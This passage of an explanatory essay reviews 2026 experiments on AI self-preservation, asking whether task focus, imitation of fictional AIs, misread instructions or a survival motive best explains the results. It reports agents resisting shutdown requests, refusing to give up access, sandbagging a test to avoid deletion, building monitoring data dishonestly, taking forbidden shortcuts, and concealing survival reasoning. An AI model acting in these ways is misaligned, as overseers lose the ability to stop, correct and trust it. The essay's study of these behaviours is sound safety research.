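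The retrained models disclaimed nearly every preference, and one would not say whether a country should welcome immigrants, so their answers about survival don't show that the new training removed a wish to survive. Kundu and colleagues did not assume that any of their models had desires. If a change of principle can reverse what a model says about survival, we can't predict much about what it would do from either answer.

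### Requests to stop

In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026) found that several models sometimes resisted shutdown to complete a simple task, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. But in a similar experiment in 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that three models always allowed shutdown once the instructions clearly gave it priority over the task.

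Both experiments used an artificial exercise. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more realistic work. It inserted a request to stop into records of agents partway through programming tasks, then had a model respond. Some requests only told the agent to stop, while others mentioned an emergency or said that the team had cancelled the task. The agent could check whether the request came from its operator.

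In 63,000 tests of seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% for bug fixes, 3.6% for command-line tasks and 1.4% for recorded sessions with real developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any setting, at 11.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

None of the main reasons that agents gave concerned their own survival. Some said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Others misunderstood the request. After receiving a message that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious.

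An agent can be right to distrust a request to stop. In another version of the experiment, agents had no way to check where a request came from, and Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of command-line tests. But it also correctly ignored 31 of 32 unauthorised requests that the researchers had planted in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32. A low rate of resistance may therefore mean only that an agent is easy to stop, whoever is asking.

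Agents resisted least when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. This fits the idea that they stay on in order to finish the task, but it is only suggestive. In the sessions with developers, agents resisted a human overseer's order almost as rarely, even though that order did not mention a cancellation.

Biyani and colleagues tested only whether agents stop when asked, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score.

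### Decisions about the agent itself

Programming rarely gives an agent reason to consider its own future. In *SURVIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report faults in its own dose checks, although the report will lead to its deactivation. Other agents have to accept shutdown, hand their work to a replacement, or advise on whether their employer should keep them.

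The agents act through simulated tools. A language model reads the whole episode and rates how far the agent resisted, on a scale from complying promptly to defeating the outcome. A fixed rule then checks the record of tool use to see whether the step the person needed happened. The model's ratings agreed well with those of human readers on episodes set aside for the comparison.

In tests of 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the person did not get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most often when deciding whether to give up access or computing power (69%), and resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle.

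Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to put agents under pressure, so these figures do not estimate what happens in ordinary use. In the basic versions, the agent typically faces permanent deletion, nobody will review its actions, and the work will probably fail without it.

Some of the cases are also debatable. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay, since the person had already delegated the decision. Many employers would prefer an agent that did this to one that decided its own future. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar rate, but in nearly nine in ten of its cases it prevented what the person needed.

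### How the scenarios separate motives

For 12 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues wrote variants that each reduced one source of pressure. They also recorded the main reason agents gave for resisting. The table shows the share of all episodes in which agents resisted for each of two reasons.

| Version of the scenarios | Cited the agent's own fate | Cited the task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with permanent deletion | 10% | 12% |
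| Restriction instead of deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts people at risk first | 11% | 6% |

A milder fate reduced only the cases of resistance in which agents cited their own fate, and a reliable fallback reduced only those in which they cited the task. This suggests that the resistance had more than one cause, since with a single cause we would expect both kinds to rise and fall together. The argument from instrumental convergence predicts the effect of the fallback.

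The effect of a milder fate is harder to explain in this way. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the overall rate of self-preservation fell from 30% to 21%, and the share of episodes in which they blocked the needed outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Restricted agents may have had less of a fate to mention, but that wouldn't explain the change in their behaviour. The change might be partly because a restricted agent can still do some of its work, whereas a deleted one can do none. If that were the whole explanation, though, agents should also have cited the task less often.

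Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios in which the agent faced the same decision but the consequences affected different parties. In one pair, a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents held back in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The notes gave the agents a good reason to hesitate, though telling the person about them would have been enough.

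In other pairs, though, agents misbehaved more often when the outcome affected them. They deliberately did badly on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. Agents preparing examples for a monitoring system did the job dishonestly in 21% of episodes when the system would monitor them, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. But when a cost cut threatened an ordinary software tool, agents protected it 64% of the time, compared with 51% when the cut threatened them, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the agents in that pair cited their own fate.

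The reasons agents gave may not have been their real ones, and may understate how often they considered their own survival. Zhang and colleagues had access to the private reasoning of three models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed self-preservation in 79 episodes. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of these, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35.

Private reasoning can also be misleading. Kimi K3 mentioned its own survival in 97% of episodes, as expected in scenarios about deletion. But it resisted in only 29%, and in those episodes its reasoning was mostly about the people who depended on it. Whether a model dismisses its survival as a reason seems to matter more than whether it mentions it. The three models resisted in 14% to 20% of episodes when they dismissed survival as a reason, and in 59% to 73% when they did not. The reasoning may have determined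 what the models did, or something else may have caused both the reasoning and the behavior.

The 12 scenarios behind the table follow much the same plot, and most models ran each scenario only twice. The simulated person also stays silent after handing over the decision. A real manager would probably ask again, and some agents that had only delayed might then comply.

### Shortcuts in ordinary tasks

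If agents protect themselves as a means to finishing a task, they should also take other forbidden shortcuts when these would help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that a remote assistant might do, such as submitting an analysis before a computer shuts down. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. Some shortcuts would have kept a system running, and others would have obtained extra resources.

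Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. The rate rose from about 2% to nearly 18% when the approved route could not succeed. In another comparison, where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it much less often if it would not help with the task. One would expect this if agents took the shortcut only as a means to complete the task.

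A warning that success was critical made no difference, and neither did adding a threat to the agent's existence. The second result seems to conflict with what Zhang and colleagues found. This may be because several of the shortcuts had nothing to do with the agent's survival, so a threat gave it no extra reason to take them. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the decision was about the agent's own future. A small effect is also hard to detect when so few agents take the shortcut.

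Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that they measured behaviour, not motives. But when they reviewed the 86 cases, they judged that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the approved route first.

When researchers emphasise a model's task in a prompt, they can easily appeal to its survival by accident. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, chose a risky option in 8.2% of test cases. The rate rose to 14.6% when the prompt emphasised the model's own value and to 46.4% when it emphasised the task. But the task prompt also included a warning that the model would "become nothing" after a shutdown, so the higher rate is not strong evidence that the task matters more.

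### Learning from stories about machines

Much of what people write about AI describes machines that turn against humans. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AIs described in their training text. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and gave them questions with two possible actions. The bad action would typically help an AI survive, avoid shutdown or gain resources.

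| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% |

The extra text described situations like those in the questions. On questions it did not cover, good examples still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while bad examples had no effect. A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% do not show that these models had learned a strong tendency to misbehave. The good examples did teach the model something, and much of their effect remained after further training as an assistant.

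Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its Claude models, some of which had responded with serious misconduct when a fictional company planned to shut them down. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model in this position treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts the way it has learned that AIs act in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that Anthropic's safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

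Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AI systems that act on them. The rate of misconduct in the shutdown scenario fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about situations like the one in the test. But the documents may have changed what the model valued as well as what it expected of fictional machines, so imitation may not explain all of the reduction.

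A model can also take the side of whatever role it has in a prompt. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered as the existing system in one run and as the proposed replacement in another, with the same test scores in both. Most models reversed their advice to favour their own role in more than 40% of cases. They emphasised the cost of switching when they were the existing system and dismissed it when they were the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its advice in only 3.5% of cases.

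Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation, where "self" means the assigned role. The network is the same in both runs, and the replacement is not yet in use, so it has no position to preserve. The models tend to argue for whichever role they are assigned. Longer reasoning made them more consistent. Qwen3-8B reversed itself in 85.6% of cases without extended reasoning and in 41.6% with it, so some of the bias may come from answering too quickly.

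### Comparing the explanations

The four explanations make different predictions about when self-preservation should weaken and when it should continue.

| Explanation | Should weaken when | Should continue when |
|---|---|---|
| Means to a task | The task ends or someone else can finish it | The agent's fate becomes milder but the task would still fail |
| Imitation | The model learns from different text or plays a different character | The model thinks the situation is only a test |
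| Misread instructions | The instructions make the priorities clear | The instructions stay unclear, whatever happens to the agent |
| Survival motive | The threat to the agent becomes milder | The task ends, the role changes and the instructions are clear |

Misread instructions explain much of this behavior, including Kimi K3's hurry to finish before its budget ran out. But some agents understood their instructions and carried on anyway. In the sessions with developers, about 60% of the refusals that Biyani and colleagues recorded came after the agent had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. Most of the agents that took a shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests had already opened the relevant rules. When the researchers repeated the hardest version with two Gemini models, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

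Agents' concern for their task explains more of their behaviour. They resisted less when someone had cancelled the work or something else could do it, and they took shortcuts mainly when these were useful. This concern does not easily explain why some agents deliberately did badly on a test to avoid being deleted, or why a milder outcome than deletion made such a difference. It might explain both if an agent regarded its whole future usefulness as its task, but then almost any concern for survival would count as concern for a task, and evidence against the explanation would be hard to find.

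In the remaining cases, agents cited their own fate, and it is hard to tell imitation from a survival motive. A fictional machine would fight harder against deletion than against a restriction, so if the agents were imitating one, we would also expect a milder fate to reduce their resistance. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote in nearly every episode that they were probably in a test, but still resisted in 29% and 48% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness of testing is not the main cause of resistance. That seems right, but imitation may explain why suspicion of a test makes so little difference, since a model can play a role without believing the scenario is real.

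Some direct evidence supports imitation, because the behaviour changed when researchers changed the training text or the character's name. There is no comparable evidence for a survival motive. Someone would have to show that a model protects itself in many different roles, after its task is over, and when clearly told to stop. Both explanations can be true, since a character that a model learned from stories might have a survival motive.

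It would help to combine the experiments by running Zhang and colleagues' scenarios on models whose training data differ only in their text about AI. If good examples of AI behavior removed the cases about the agent's own fate but left those about the task, imitation would be the better explanation of the cases that disappeared.

### Whether anything was at stake for the models

None of these results shows that the system itself had anything at stake. The deletions were fictional, and the same network played the pharmacy agent in one episode and the coding agent in the next. It was in the same condition afterwards whether or not the agent in the story survived. Chin, who reviewed three earlier sets of experiments, notes that none of the groups claimed that present models have a stake in their own existence.

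Even if an agent believed the threat of deletion was real, that belief is not evidence that deletion would be bad for it. When someone mistakes a toy gun for a real one, his fear shows that he values his life, but in his case we already know that he has a life to lose.

Even proof that a model had a survival motive would not settle this question. Developers could presumably train a model to have staying switched on as a final goal, much as Ashby built a machine that kept its magnets centred. But even if the model argued against its own shutdown, people would still maintain the computers that store it, so by the standards of Jonas and Jaeger it would be doing nothing to keep itself in existence.

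It is also unclear whether the agent would be trying to preserve the current session, its memory, its job or the network that many agents share. An experimenter could threaten one of these at a time and vary which one the prompt calls "you". If the agent protected whatever the prompt called "you", it would probably be defending a role. If it protected the same thing however the prompt described it, a survival motive would be much more plausible, though it would still be unclear whether the model would be any worse off without that thing.
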